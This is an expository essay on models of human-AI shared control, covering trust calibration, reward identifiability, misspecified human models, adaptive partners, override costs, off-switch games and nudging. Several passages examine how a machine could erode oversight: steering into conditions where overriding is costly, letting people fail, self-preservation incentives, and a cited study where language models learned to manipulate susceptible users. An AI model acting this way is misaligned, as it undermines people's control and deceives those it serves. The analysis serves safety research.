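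The finding of undertrust depends on how the researchers measured the AI's evidence, which was by its accuracy on each question over as many as 50 attempts. Participants saw only one response and couldn't know that accuracy, so some of their caution may have been reasonable. People may also overrate themselves instead of underrating the AI, and the two errors can lead to similar final answers. In an interview from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which overconfidence in one's own information explained most of the departures from Bayes' rule. Telling overconfident people how good the AI is might do little to correct their error.

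### Explaining instead of measuring again

Repeated readings reduce the person's doubt about one rock, but they don't change the low opinion of the sensor that causes it. If an explanation could raise the accuracy the person assumes from 55% to 80%, it would take two good readings instead of eleven to raise their confidence in any rock above 0.9. But the person might not believe an explanation from a machine whose judgement they already doubt. In that case, the rover could take a reading from a distance, then drive to the rock and check it on the spot, where both partners trust the result. If the person's opinion of the sensor has only the weight of four earlier readings, five readings confirmed this way would raise their estimate of its accuracy to 80%. The shopping robot taught people what it could pick up in a similar way.

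The 2022 model allows neither method, because the machine can't explain anything and the person's sensor model is part of a fixed type. Çelikok and colleagues leave both to future work. They suggest that the machine could present its predictions and that an adaptive person could learn a better sensor model.

Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reduce people's overreliance on AI and sometimes increased it. Their model suggests this could happen when an explanation lists evidence the person already has, because they may mistake it for new support. An explanation should instead help them identify what is new. Simply raising trust can also backfire. At an overlap of 0.8, a person with a trust of 0.285 is never worse off for having advice, even if they ignore the overlap. If an explanation raised their trust to 1, any AI with less than 60% of their capability would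 make them less accurate.

Kong and colleagues estimated how better-calibrated trust would affect accuracy in ChatBench. Where the person and the AI disagreed, they replaced the person's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. For GPT-4o, this meant siding with the AI in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%, and it raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. For Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers think this is because participants could read the response and judge its reasoning, while the simulation used only confidence and accuracy. If so, the content of an answer can help people catch a weak AI's mistakes.

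They also recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, which would reduce the overlap. WebWire describes an interface for cases where an AI's agreement might reinforce a radiologist's wrong diagnosis. It would show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other evidence. The machine in a centaur could similarly choose readings that would tell the person something new, but a machine that selects what the person sees can also steer what they believe.

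## What if the person does not fit the model, or changes?

When a driver overrides a car, the car learns which action the driver prefers and that the value gap was larger than $c_h$, but not the size of the gap or of $c_h$. A driver who sees a gap of 0.5 and has a $c_h$ of 0.3 responds exactly like one who sees a gap of 5 and has a $c_h$ of 3. Multiplying all of a person's rewards and their $c_h$ by the same positive number changes none of their responses, so the car can never learn that number from overrides. Only the ratio of effort to reward is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data would determine it.

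Çelikok and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving the machine the task's rewards, which fixed the scale. The ambiguity would also not matter for a machine that only has to predict one person's responses. But a car with two passengers who disagree couldn't infer from their overrides which of them cares more.

Other ambiguities affect what the machine should do for a single person. A passenger who stops for a doughnut may have a weakness for doughnuts or may like them best. The car can often tell which by proposing the detour around the doughnut shop early, because someone who likes doughnuts best would object even when the shop is far away. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some ambiguities remain however much the machine observes.

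They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that gets from one to the other. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the rewards and always produce the behaviour in question. So even a machine that could predict a person perfectly would not have ruled out a single reward function. For example, all of these explanations fit every trip a passenger could make:

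- The passenger wants exactly what they choose at each moment.
- The passenger wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The passenger wants the opposite of what they choose and makes the worst choice every time.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards, and by that measure the three are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the planner and the rewards of the true explanation also gives a false one of about the same length. These results hold for any programming language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these three. One of their arguments is that a full account of someone's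 biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

If two types give the same probability to every response, a Bayesian machine multiplies the probability of both by the same factor after each response, so the odds between them never change. If the designer sets the starting odds at 99 to 1 in favour of "has a weakness for doughnuts" over "always does the opposite of what they want", the odds will still be 99 to 1 after a thousand trips.

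This also suggests a reply to the theorem, because a sensible prior is enough if its initial assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will determine the rest. The centaur model makes two strong assumptions: the machine knows the task's rewards, and the person plans sensibly apart from one or two specified biases. Under these assumptions, about ten responses were enough to identify the simulated person in Food Shelter. But a designer with different assumptions could interpret the same overrides differently. Asking people about their biases doesn't fully solve the problem, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions.

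### One careless override

The machine can also fail when the true type is on its list. As the ten-trip example showed, one accidental override can permanently rule out the true type if the model allows each type only one response.

The simplest repair is a *slip rate*. Suppose the car assumes that people follow the override rule 95% of the time and do the opposite in the other 5%. An override of the shortcut then has a probability of 0.95 if $c_h$ is 0.1 or 0.3, and 0.05 if it is 0.5. This shifts the odds against 0.5 by a factor of 19, and one later acceptance of the shortcut shifts them back by the same factor. For a person whose $c_h$ really is 0.5, the probability that the car gives to the true value changes like this:

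| Responses to the shortcut so far | No slips allowed | 5% slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| One override by mistake | 0% | 3% |
| The same, then one acceptance | No type fits | 33% |
| The same, then two acceptances | No type fits | 90% |

However, the car gets this evidence only if it proposes the shortcut again. After the override, the detour looks like the better proposal, but the person's acceptance of it doesn't help the car distinguish a $c_h$ of 0.3 from one of 0.5. By my calculation, with odds of 19 to 1 against the true type, trying the shortcut again is worth the risk only if at least about forty trips remain. Over ten trips, a car that plans well will never correct the error, even though Bayes' rule now allows the correction.

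A slip rate also slows learning. A rate of 5% reduces the most information a yes-or-no response can provide from one bit to 0.71. The calculation treats slips as independent, but a tired driver might make the same mistake five times in one evening, which would shift the odds by a factor of more than two million towards the wrong type.

### How wrong can the model be?

People can also differ from the model in systematic ways that a slip rate can't describe. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards, first with the correct model of the bias and then with a standard model of *noisy rationality*, in which people mostly choose the better action but make random errors. Using the wrong model reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than any difference between the biases did. In one example, a person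 who looks only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the standard model, the person is assumed to have considered both, which leads to the wrong inference that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to them as the larger one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how fast such errors grow. A machine watches someone perform a task and picks the rewards that would make the observed actions most likely under its model of people. They first show that if actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, then for any set of observations there can exist a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's behaviour at exactly the actions that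 the machine happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real person would differ from the model in exactly those places.

Their second result is a guarantee under an extra condition. Let $r$ be the parameters of the person's true rewards and $\hat r$ the machine's estimate. Let $\pi$ be the person's actual policy and $\hat\pi$ the machine's model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat r - r\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi \,\Vert\, \hat\pi)\big],$$

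where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations that the person encounters. The constant $\kappa$ measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions changes with the assumed rewards. So halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the rewards. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes people less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, a higher reward for chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Many models of behaviour satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

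A strict override rule has infinite divergence from anyone who ever slips, because it assigns zero probability to slips. A model with a 1% slip rate has a divergence of only about 0.04 from a person who slips 5% of the time, so even a rough slip rate is much better than none.

The guarantee is less helpful for predicting the size of the error. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on $D$ for people who discount the future more steeply than the machine assumes. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 for the person and 0.95 for the model, the limit is 100, more than twice the largest divergence possible in such a task.

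Their experiments are more encouraging. They gave simulated people mistaken beliefs about the dynamics of three small gridworlds and of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Some gridworld players were also short-sighted, and some Lunar Lander players had not finished learning the game. In each case, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards.

They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers mixed more of the real behaviour into the machine's model, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. But they represented that behaviour with a single policy that imitated all ten players, so the test doesn't show how well a model fits any one of them. The machine also learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas in a centaur a wrong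 estimate affects what the machine proposes next and therefore what it can learn, as when the car stopped proposing the shortcut.

The usual protection against a wrong model is a wider prior, with more kinds of people in it. A wider prior takes more computing time, since adding one more trait with 20 possible values would turn the 2,000 candidate passengers in the doughnut experiment into 40,000. Refreshing the particles during the interaction adds candidates only near those the machine already has. A wider prior can also make people harder to tell apart, because more explanations fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a machine that considered every planner possible, without favouring any, could learn nothing about what the person wants.

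### When both partners adapt

Much of the research on partners who don't match each other's expectations uses the cooking game Overcooked. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained AI cooks by having them play with copies of themselves. These cooks did very well with each other and much worse with people. Cooks trained with a model of human play did better with people. Later researchers trained AI cooks with larger and more varied groups of partners, or gave them networks that infer a partner's strategy from recent play.

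*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the partners in this kind of training usually don't react to the AI. It also reproduces the older failure. Cooks that had learned together with one partner always succeeded with that partner, but succeeded only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both cooks preferred the same recipe. The paper attributes this to private signals that the original partners had developed during training.

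Modelling a person who reacts to the machine leads to nested beliefs. The interactive POMDPs of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi organise these beliefs into levels. A level-0 driver thinks only about the road. A level-1 car has a belief about the road and about which kind of level-0 driver it faces. A level-2 driver has a belief about the road and about the level-1 car, including what that car currently believes about drivers. At level $l$, the hidden state is a pair from $S \times M_{l-1}$, where $M_{l-1}$ is the set of possible models of the partner one level down. From level 2 upwards, each of these models contains a belief.

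The number of possible beliefs grows quickly. Suppose there are three types of driver, and the car rounds each probability to the nearest 10%. The car can then have 66 beliefs about the driver. If the driver is unsure which of those 66 beliefs the car has, and also rounds to the nearest 10%, the driver can have more than 800 billion beliefs about the car. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this growth by using the machine-optimistic human.

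In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a way to represent people who adapt that requires less computation. In their bounded-memory model, the person remembers only the last few steps. If the robot has been following a different strategy from theirs, they switch to it with a fixed probability, called their *adaptability*, and otherwise keep their own. The robot has to infer this probability. It can insist on a better strategy if the person is adaptable, or give way if they are stubborn, to avoid losing their trust.

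For instance, if half of all people are adaptable and switch 80% of the time when the robot insists, and the other half switch 10% of the time, then one refusal lowers the probability that a person is adaptable from 50% to 18%. A second refusal lowers it to below 5%. The short memory keeps the model small because the robot doesn't have to track everything the person has seen. But someone who needs ten demonstrations before changing their mind will look stubborn after two.

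NestRL builds the levels into training instead. Its fixed strategies are level 0, the simulated people who learned to adapt to them are level 1, and the robot trained with those people is level 2. The robot uses a network that summarises the history of play, without calculating nested beliefs, and training with these partners rewards it for anticipating their reactions. The partners' policies stay fixed while the robot learns, so the robot and its partners can't develop private signals together.

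To check whether the gains came from this training or from the robot's particular network, Biswas and colleagues trained five other networks in the same way. These are the success rates with adaptive partners that the robots had not met before:

| Network | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
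| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Every network did better with nested training, and three of them scored higher than NestRL's own network. Each was tested with partners that used the same kind of network, so scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable. But the gain within each row is good evidence that the choice of training partners matters more than network design.

In a harder version of the game, each partner could make only some of the recipes. The robot learned to pick up one ingredient and wait for a reaction. In 61% of the cases where the partner couldn't make that recipe, the robot switched to one they could make. Only 21% of those attempts succeeded, so the robot often found out too late. Its overall success rate was 77%, compared with 28% to 41% for the other networks, but those had only their original training.

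Biswas and colleagues also tested their robot with 25 people, each of whom played with both NestRL and PACE. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p = 0.024$). Within a round of five episodes, results improved with NestRL and stayed flat with PACE. People also rated NestRL as more adaptive, so the robot's habit of committing to a recipe first did not put most of them off. However, the study used PACE with its original training, not the version that had scored 83% in simulation. The study therefore supports nested training but does not show that the rest of NestRL is needed.

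Stopping at level 2 is still an assumption about people, and it may fail with someone who also expects to lead. More training may not fully solve this problem. Biswas and colleagues cite a proof by Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games.

### Changing goals

People also change for reasons unrelated to the machine. The centaur model treats a person's type as fixed, so old evidence always counts as much as new evidence. Suppose someone with a $c_h$ of 0.3 overrides the shortcut ten times, then gets used to the car, and their $c_h$ rises to 0.5. With a slip rate of 5%, the car would need ten acceptances to get back to even odds between 0.3 and 0.5.

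*Forgetting* avoids this by assuming that the type may change. If the car allows a 2% chance of a change between trips, its belief in the old value can't become extreme, and two acceptances raise the probability of the new value to about 89%. But two slips in a row would mislead the car just as quickly. Forgetting can also discard evidence that is still useful, such as the early steps of a recipe.

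A robot can instead look for signs that the person has changed their mind. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that helps someone cook one of 30 recipes without being told which. It keeps several lists of the person's past actions, each grouping actions that might belong to the same recipe. If the person is making a salad and reaches for chocolate, it may be that no list fits any recipe the robot knows, in which case the robot infers that the goal has changed.

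If a new action doesn't fit, the robot drops the most specialised past actions first and keeps those that many recipes share, until the rest fit a recipe together with the new action. Chopped vegetables, for example, may still be useful if the salad has become a stew. The robot then does jobs common to many of the remaining recipes. This leaves the more specific jobs to the person, whose choice among them reveals the new goal.

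Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ways of switching from one recipe to another. They compared their robot with an earlier method that uses forgetting and judges the goal mainly from recent actions. After a switch, their robot identified the goal sooner and needed fewer extra steps, even when the simulated person made a mistake 10% of the time. The two robots also chose their own actions differently, so detecting changes may not explain the whole gain. In the only test with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook.

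This kind of *surprise detection* requires a list of possible goals and many of the ways to reach them. An unusual way of making a salad, or a simple mistake, could look like a change of mind. A real change can go unnoticed while the old and new recipes share the same steps, but the robot's help is still useful during that time. Planning took two to five seconds per action on a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable in a kitchen but far too slow for a car.

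### Advice that people stop hearing

The machine itself can change a person for the worse. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver who parks in their own garage every day and gets a collision warning each time. The driver may learn to ignore the warnings, including those that matter.

In their model, the person's *engagement* $e$ is the probability that they follow the AI's advice. It changes with experience:

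$$e' = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,e & \text{if the AI gave advice the person didn't need} \\ e + \eta\,(1-e) & \text{if the advice prevented a mistake, or the person made one.} \end{cases}$$

If the AI stays silent and the person gets it right, engagement stays the same. With $\eta = 0.3$, five unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 100% to 17%. The AI can't see engagement $e$, so it treats the problem as a POMDP and infers $e$ from the person's decisions.

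Steyvers and Mayer simulated a person who is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. In a run of 100 decisions that alternated between the two, the person was right 91% of the time when the AI planned when to give advice, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. In their wider comparison, the corresponding figures under the standard settings were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so most of the benefit came from having advice, and timing it well added three percentage points. When the person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to always give advice.

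These results come only from simulations, which generously assume that the AI's advice is always right and that people always know whether they would have made the correct decision without it. Real people may find it harder to recognise help they didn't need, or may lose patience for other reasons.

The centaur model can't represent this loss of engagement, because $c_h$ doesn't change with experience. Its machine can't stay silent either, and can at most propose what the person would have done anyway. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, engagement also rises when the AI stays silent and the person makes a mistake. Their planner still gave advice in unfamiliar situations, but under other settings, the better plan for a machine that looks far enough ahead could be to let someone fail so that they listen next time.

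## How much influence does the person keep over the joint decisions?

Formally, the person in a centaur keeps complete control. Çelikok and colleagues made it a design principle that the protocol never takes an option away from the person. Many rules for high-risk AI likewise require a human to make the final decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They add that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to check what a system does.

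The right to override can also differ from influence over the result, as the ten-trip example shows. The three possible people in it have the same opinion of the routes and differ only in $c_h$, the effort of overriding. From the third trip onwards, when the car has finished its tests, each trip goes like this:

| $c_h$ | Car proposes | Person overrides | Person's loss per trip, by their own estimate |
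|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The person's own route | Never | 0 |
| 0.3 | The detour | Never | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | The shortcut | Never | 0.4 |

The three pairs look equally harmonious to an observer, but only the first person gets the route they want. The other two mind the shortcut and the detour as much as the first does, but they have less influence because objecting is harder for them.

Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to measure who decides. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) makes a related point about AI models that work through a maze with a person. At each step, the model can move its own figure, direct the person to move, or let the person decide. Two models may involve the person equally often, one because it recognises when the person is better placed and the other because it can't solve the maze alone. When the models involved the person, the models still influenced the direction.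 On the first decision, no model handed over a move without making a recommendation.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations into five levels of human agency, from the AI handling a task alone to complete human involvement. Most of the levels are defined by how much input the AI needs from the person, not by how much the person's wishes affect the outcome. The car needs no input from any of the three people once it has finished its tests.

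### How much can the person lose?

The override rule limits the person's losses. Çelikok and colleagues don't calculate the limit, but it follows from their model if the person is time-consistent, meaning they discount exponentially or not at all.

Let $g_t$ be the value gap of the action that reaches the world at step $t$, and $r_t$ the reward the person gets from it. By the definition of the gap, $V_h(b_t) = Q_h(b_t, a_t) + g_t$, and $Q_h$ is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step. Substituting this equation into itself, step after step, gives

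$$V_h(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lambda^t r_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lambda^t g_t\Big].$$

The left side is what the person would expect if everything went their way without any effort. The first term on the right is what they expect from the actions that actually happen, so the second term is what they lose by allowing proposals they consider worse than their own. A proposal they allow has a gap of at most $c_h$. An override has no gap but costs $c_h$ in effort. Either way they lose at most $c_h$ per step, and over $T$ steps without discounting,

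$$\text{total loss} \le T\,c_h.$$

In the Food Shelter experiment, with 100 steps and a $c_h$ of 0.05, the limit is 5 units, the value of five pieces of food. For someone with a $c_h$ of 0.5, the highest value the machine considered, the limit is 50. If extended use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, $c_h$ may rise over time, and the limit would rise in proportion.

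In an invented example close to the limit, a passenger loses 0.02 for each block of driving, and the car drives one block away from their destination. The passenger expects it to turn round at once, so they count two extra blocks, a gap of 0.04. This is less than their $c_h$ of 0.05, so they don't override the car, and they face the same choice on the next block. After 100 blocks they have lost 4.0 by their own estimate, though no single proposal was worth overriding. Real passengers would probably take over much sooner, since the takeovers recorded in *Q-OIL* seemed to depend on progress over several steps.

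The limit also protects the person, who by their own estimate never does worse than if they had overridden the machine at every step. But their estimate may be wrong. In Food Shelter, the person counted each diagonal move they allowed as a small loss, even though those moves helped the pair earn more.

The calculation doesn't work for the passenger who is tempted by doughnuts. They discount hyperbolically, so their gaps at different steps are on different scales, and they would not recognise the sum as their loss at any step.

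### Overriding to change what comes next

A person can reduce these losses by overriding proposals they would otherwise accept. In the ten-trip example, two such overrides lead the car to stop making those proposals, which cuts the loss for someone with a $c_h$ of 0.5 from 4.0 to 1.0. These figures are also calculations from the override rule, not results from the 2022 paper.

The pretence becomes worthwhile at three trips, as does having the car try the shortcut first. With exactly three, the best version is to override the shortcut and then accept two detours, for a loss of 0.9 instead of 1.2.

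This is good for the person if they are right about the routes, because they have corrected a car that would have kept exploiting their reluctance to object. If the car is right, they have saved 3.0 only according to their own mistaken estimate, and have given up a route that was worth 1.0 more on each of ten trips.

In the centaur model, a machine-optimistic person never signals to the machine by overriding a proposal they would rather allow. The machine also never infers that an override is such a signal, because none of its candidate people would send one.

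*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the general difficulty that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each possible goal. An override of the detour identifies a person with a $c_h$ of 0.1 only if the other two types would not override it. If all three types would, the car should still give each type a probability of one third after an override.

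A car that accounted for this could wait to propose the detour until the last trip, when nobody gains by pretending. The detour would then be worth 0.33 on average, the same as on a single trip with a new person. The car could also keep proposing detours on earlier trips despite being overridden. Each time a person with a $c_h$ of 0.5 overrides a detour, they lose 0.3 more than if they had allowed it, so they can't keep overriding for long without a reward. Each side would then be waiting for the other to give in. David Kreps and Robert Wilson analysed games of this kind in 1982 and showed that even a small chance of facing a really tough opponent can make it worthwhile for others to act tough for most of the game. In the ten-trip example, that chance is one in three. But a car that reasons this way needs beliefs about what the person believes about the car, which the optimism assumption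 was meant to avoid.

### What does an override tell the machine?

In the centaur model, the machine learns from an override what the person will accept. Other research uses overrides as evidence of what the person wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees a person's actions but not their goal. The goal is the hidden state of a POMDP, and the assistant infers it while helping. Even if every action has a deterministic effect, finding the best way to help is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient method for all cases almost certainly doesn't exist.

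Çelikok and colleagues point out that the assistant in this model can act without permission. In a more restricted version, which is closer to a centaur, the assistant offers a helper action at each step, and the person has to accept it if it serves their goal. Otherwise they take their own action, and the assistant receives no penalty. Effort doesn't affect the decision, so a refusal can only mean that the helper action doesn't serve the person's goal.

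The two readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose one car starts with an 80% probability that the shortcut suits the person, and assumes that the person rejects a suitable route 10% of the time and an unsuitable one 90% of the time. After one override, the probability that the shortcut suits them falls to 31%. The car in the ten-trip example still values the shortcut at 1.0 and changes only its estimate of $c_h$. If both cars then learn that the person has become too tired to object, the second car proposes the shortcut again. The first car doesn't, because it now estimates that the shortcut probably doesn't suit the person.

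Models in which a machine works for a person's goal without fully knowing it are usually called *assistance games*. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one to ask why a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The action is worth $U$ to the person and being off is worth 0. The robot has only a belief about $U$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets it go ahead, its gain from waiting is

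$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

A person who knows $U$ and decides rationally stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. The robot gains because the person has information the robot lacks. If the robot is already certain of $U$, a rational person makes the same choice the robot would have made, and an irrational one may do worse.

A simple case shows how much error the robot should tolerate. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability $q$, which is above one half, and $-1$ otherwise, and the person judges it wrongly with probability $p$. Acting at once is worth $2q - 1$, and waiting for the person to decide is worth $q - p$. Waiting is better if $p < 1 - q$, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is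 95% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

Making the robot very uncertain about what the person wants does not solve the problem either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that such a robot has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper leaves the repeated game for later work, although repetition is what makes strategic overriding worthwhile.

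The machine in the centaur experiments is certain of the task's rewards, so by this argument it has no reason of its own to defer. It defers because the protocol doesn't let it bypass the person and because each rejection reduces its reward by $c_m$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that doesn't treat being switched off as a sign that its estimate is wrong probably has an incentive to preserve itself or to switch itself off.

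A centaur's machine can't disable the override, but it may be able to make overriding harder. Çelikok and colleagues let the penalty for overriding, $c_h$, depend on the situation, although they keep it constant in their experiments. Suppose $c_h$ is 0.3 for a driver in light traffic and 0.6 in heavy traffic. The driver would reject a shortcut with a gap of 0.4 in light traffic but allow it in heavy traffic. A car that plans ahead would therefore wait for heavy traffic to propose the shortcut, or steer into heavy traffic first. The car would still be following the protocol, because the driver could override at any time.

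### Which of the passenger's wishes should count?

Çelikok and colleagues describe their machine as *nudging* people towards better decisions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, using it to mean steering people's choices so that they end up better off by their own judgement, without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. The centaur protocol fits this description fairly well. Çelikok and colleagues explicitly reject earlier proposals to help people with inconsistent preferences by removing tempting options.

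The doughnut example makes a good case for nudging. The passenger asked the car to help them eat healthily, will regret the doughnut, and can refuse the detour. If the car simply deferred to their choice at the shop door, it would disregard their earlier choice to get help.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the view, behind many such arguments, that a person is a rational agent with consistent preferences trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. On this view, a good policy works out what the inner agent wants. They find no evidence in psychology that such an agent exists. They imagine someone with unlimited powers of reasoning and self-control who still feels more like eating cake when it is at the front of the counter. This person hasn't made any error of reasoning, so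 correcting errors can't reveal a "true" preference between cake and fruit.

The objection applies to the centaur model because it includes an objective task model, in which the passenger's rewards add up without discounting. In both main experiments, the machine's model is closer to the objective one by design. That assumption is easy to defend in Food Shelter, where the disagreement is about how often diagonal moves fail. Anyone can count the failures, and a person who saw the figures would presumably change their mind.

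In the doughnut example, the passenger's one factual mistake is expecting to resist. The car could correct it by telling them that they stopped at the shop on each of the last four trips, then let them choose the route. Whether they should prefer ten points over the whole evening to a large pleasure right now isn't a factual question. Infante and colleagues would say that the passenger may have no settled answer for the car to discover. I think the car's detour is still defensible because the passenger asked for help with a particular weakness, not because a simpler sum of rewards is what they "really" want. A car that inferred the weakness and acted on it without being asked would need a different justification.

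### When machines learn to change people

The examples so far concern influence over single decisions. A machine may also learn to change how a person plays or what they want. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Joey Hong, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people working together, including in the cooking game Overcooked. The recordings contained no examples of successful influence, but the agents learned to steer their partners towards better play on new tasks by combining pieces of the recorded play. They could change a partner's overall strategy as well as single moves. A better score was good for both players in these tasks, but the method works for whatever score the designer chooses.

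Preferences are harder to handle because a change in them also changes the standard for judging the machine. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that the person's reward function is part of the state and the machine's actions can alter it. The designer then has to choose which version of the person's reward function to use when judging the outcome.

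In an invented example, a person dislikes the shortcut by 0.4 per trip. After five shortcuts they get used to it, and from then on they like it by 0.2. Over 20 trips, the shortcut is worth:

| Who judges | Value of 20 shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The person as they were at the start | −8.0 |
| The person as they are on each trip | +1.0 |
| The person as they are at the end | +4.0 |

If the car maximises how the person feels on each trip, it will try to change them whenever it plans more than 15 trips ahead. This example shows why Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can partly reduce unwanted influence. They also compare eight definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences can change. Each definition either encourages influence that the person may not want or makes the machine too cautious.

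Because the centaur model treats a person's type as fixed, its planner never simulates a change in their preferences. It therefore can't plan to change them, though it may do so by accident. A machine that learns by trial and error from people's reactions lacks this protection. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. The ability to infer a person's type lets a centaur help different people in different ways, but it also makes this kind of targeting possible. Although the users in the study were simulated, testing on a random sample of real users could easily miss the same behaviour.

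### How could a designer protect the person's say?

The simplest setting to adjust is $c_m$, the machine's penalty for each override. It protects people only indirectly, because the machine pays nothing for a proposal that the person dislikes but allows. This is how the ten trips turn out for a person with a $c_h$ of 0.5 under different settings:

| Setting | Car's total | Person's loss, by their own estimate |
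|---|---|---|
| $c_m = 0.2$ | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| $c_m = 1$ | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| $c_m = 4$ | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| $c_h$ known from the start, any $c_m$ of zero or more | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| $c_h$ known, total gap limited to 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A high $c_m$ helps this person only until the car learns how reluctant they are to object. Rewarding the car for overrides would create another problem. If $c_m$ were $-0.1$, a car that had learned that its driver's $c_h$ was 0.1 would propose the shortcut on every trip just to have the driver reject it.

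The last row adds a limit on cumulative deviation. The car adds up the estimated gaps of everything the person has allowed and stops when the total reaches 1.0. Its best plan is then to take five detours and follow the person's own route after that. The person also has less reason to pretend, since pretending could gain them at most 0.5 instead of 3.0. But if the car is right about the routes, the limit removes most of the benefit of working together. The limit also relies on the car's estimates of the gaps, and if the car's objective favors getting the shortcut accepted, estimates that are too low would serve that objective.

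The machine could also disclose what it is doing. The car could say that it is taking a detour to avoid the doughnut shop. A nudge that works only if the person doesn't know about it is harder to defend than one they would accept knowingly. In a 2015 study of forms for end-of-life care, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that telling people that a default was meant to influence them did little to weaken its effect. But if the car also disclosed how it interprets overrides, people would learn how to make it give up, and it could no longer take their overrides at face value.

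The designer can also change what happens when the person does nothing. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant only gives advice, so a person who ignores it gets their own choice, whereas a person who does nothing in a centaur gets the machine's. Under De Peuter and Kaski's acceptance rule with $w = 2$, someone who rates the shortcut 0.4 worse than their own route would follow advice to take it on about three trips in ten. In a centaur, the person with a $c_h$ of 0.5 lets the machine take it every time. But with an advice-only assistant, the person has to do all the acting, which defeats the purpose of an automated car.

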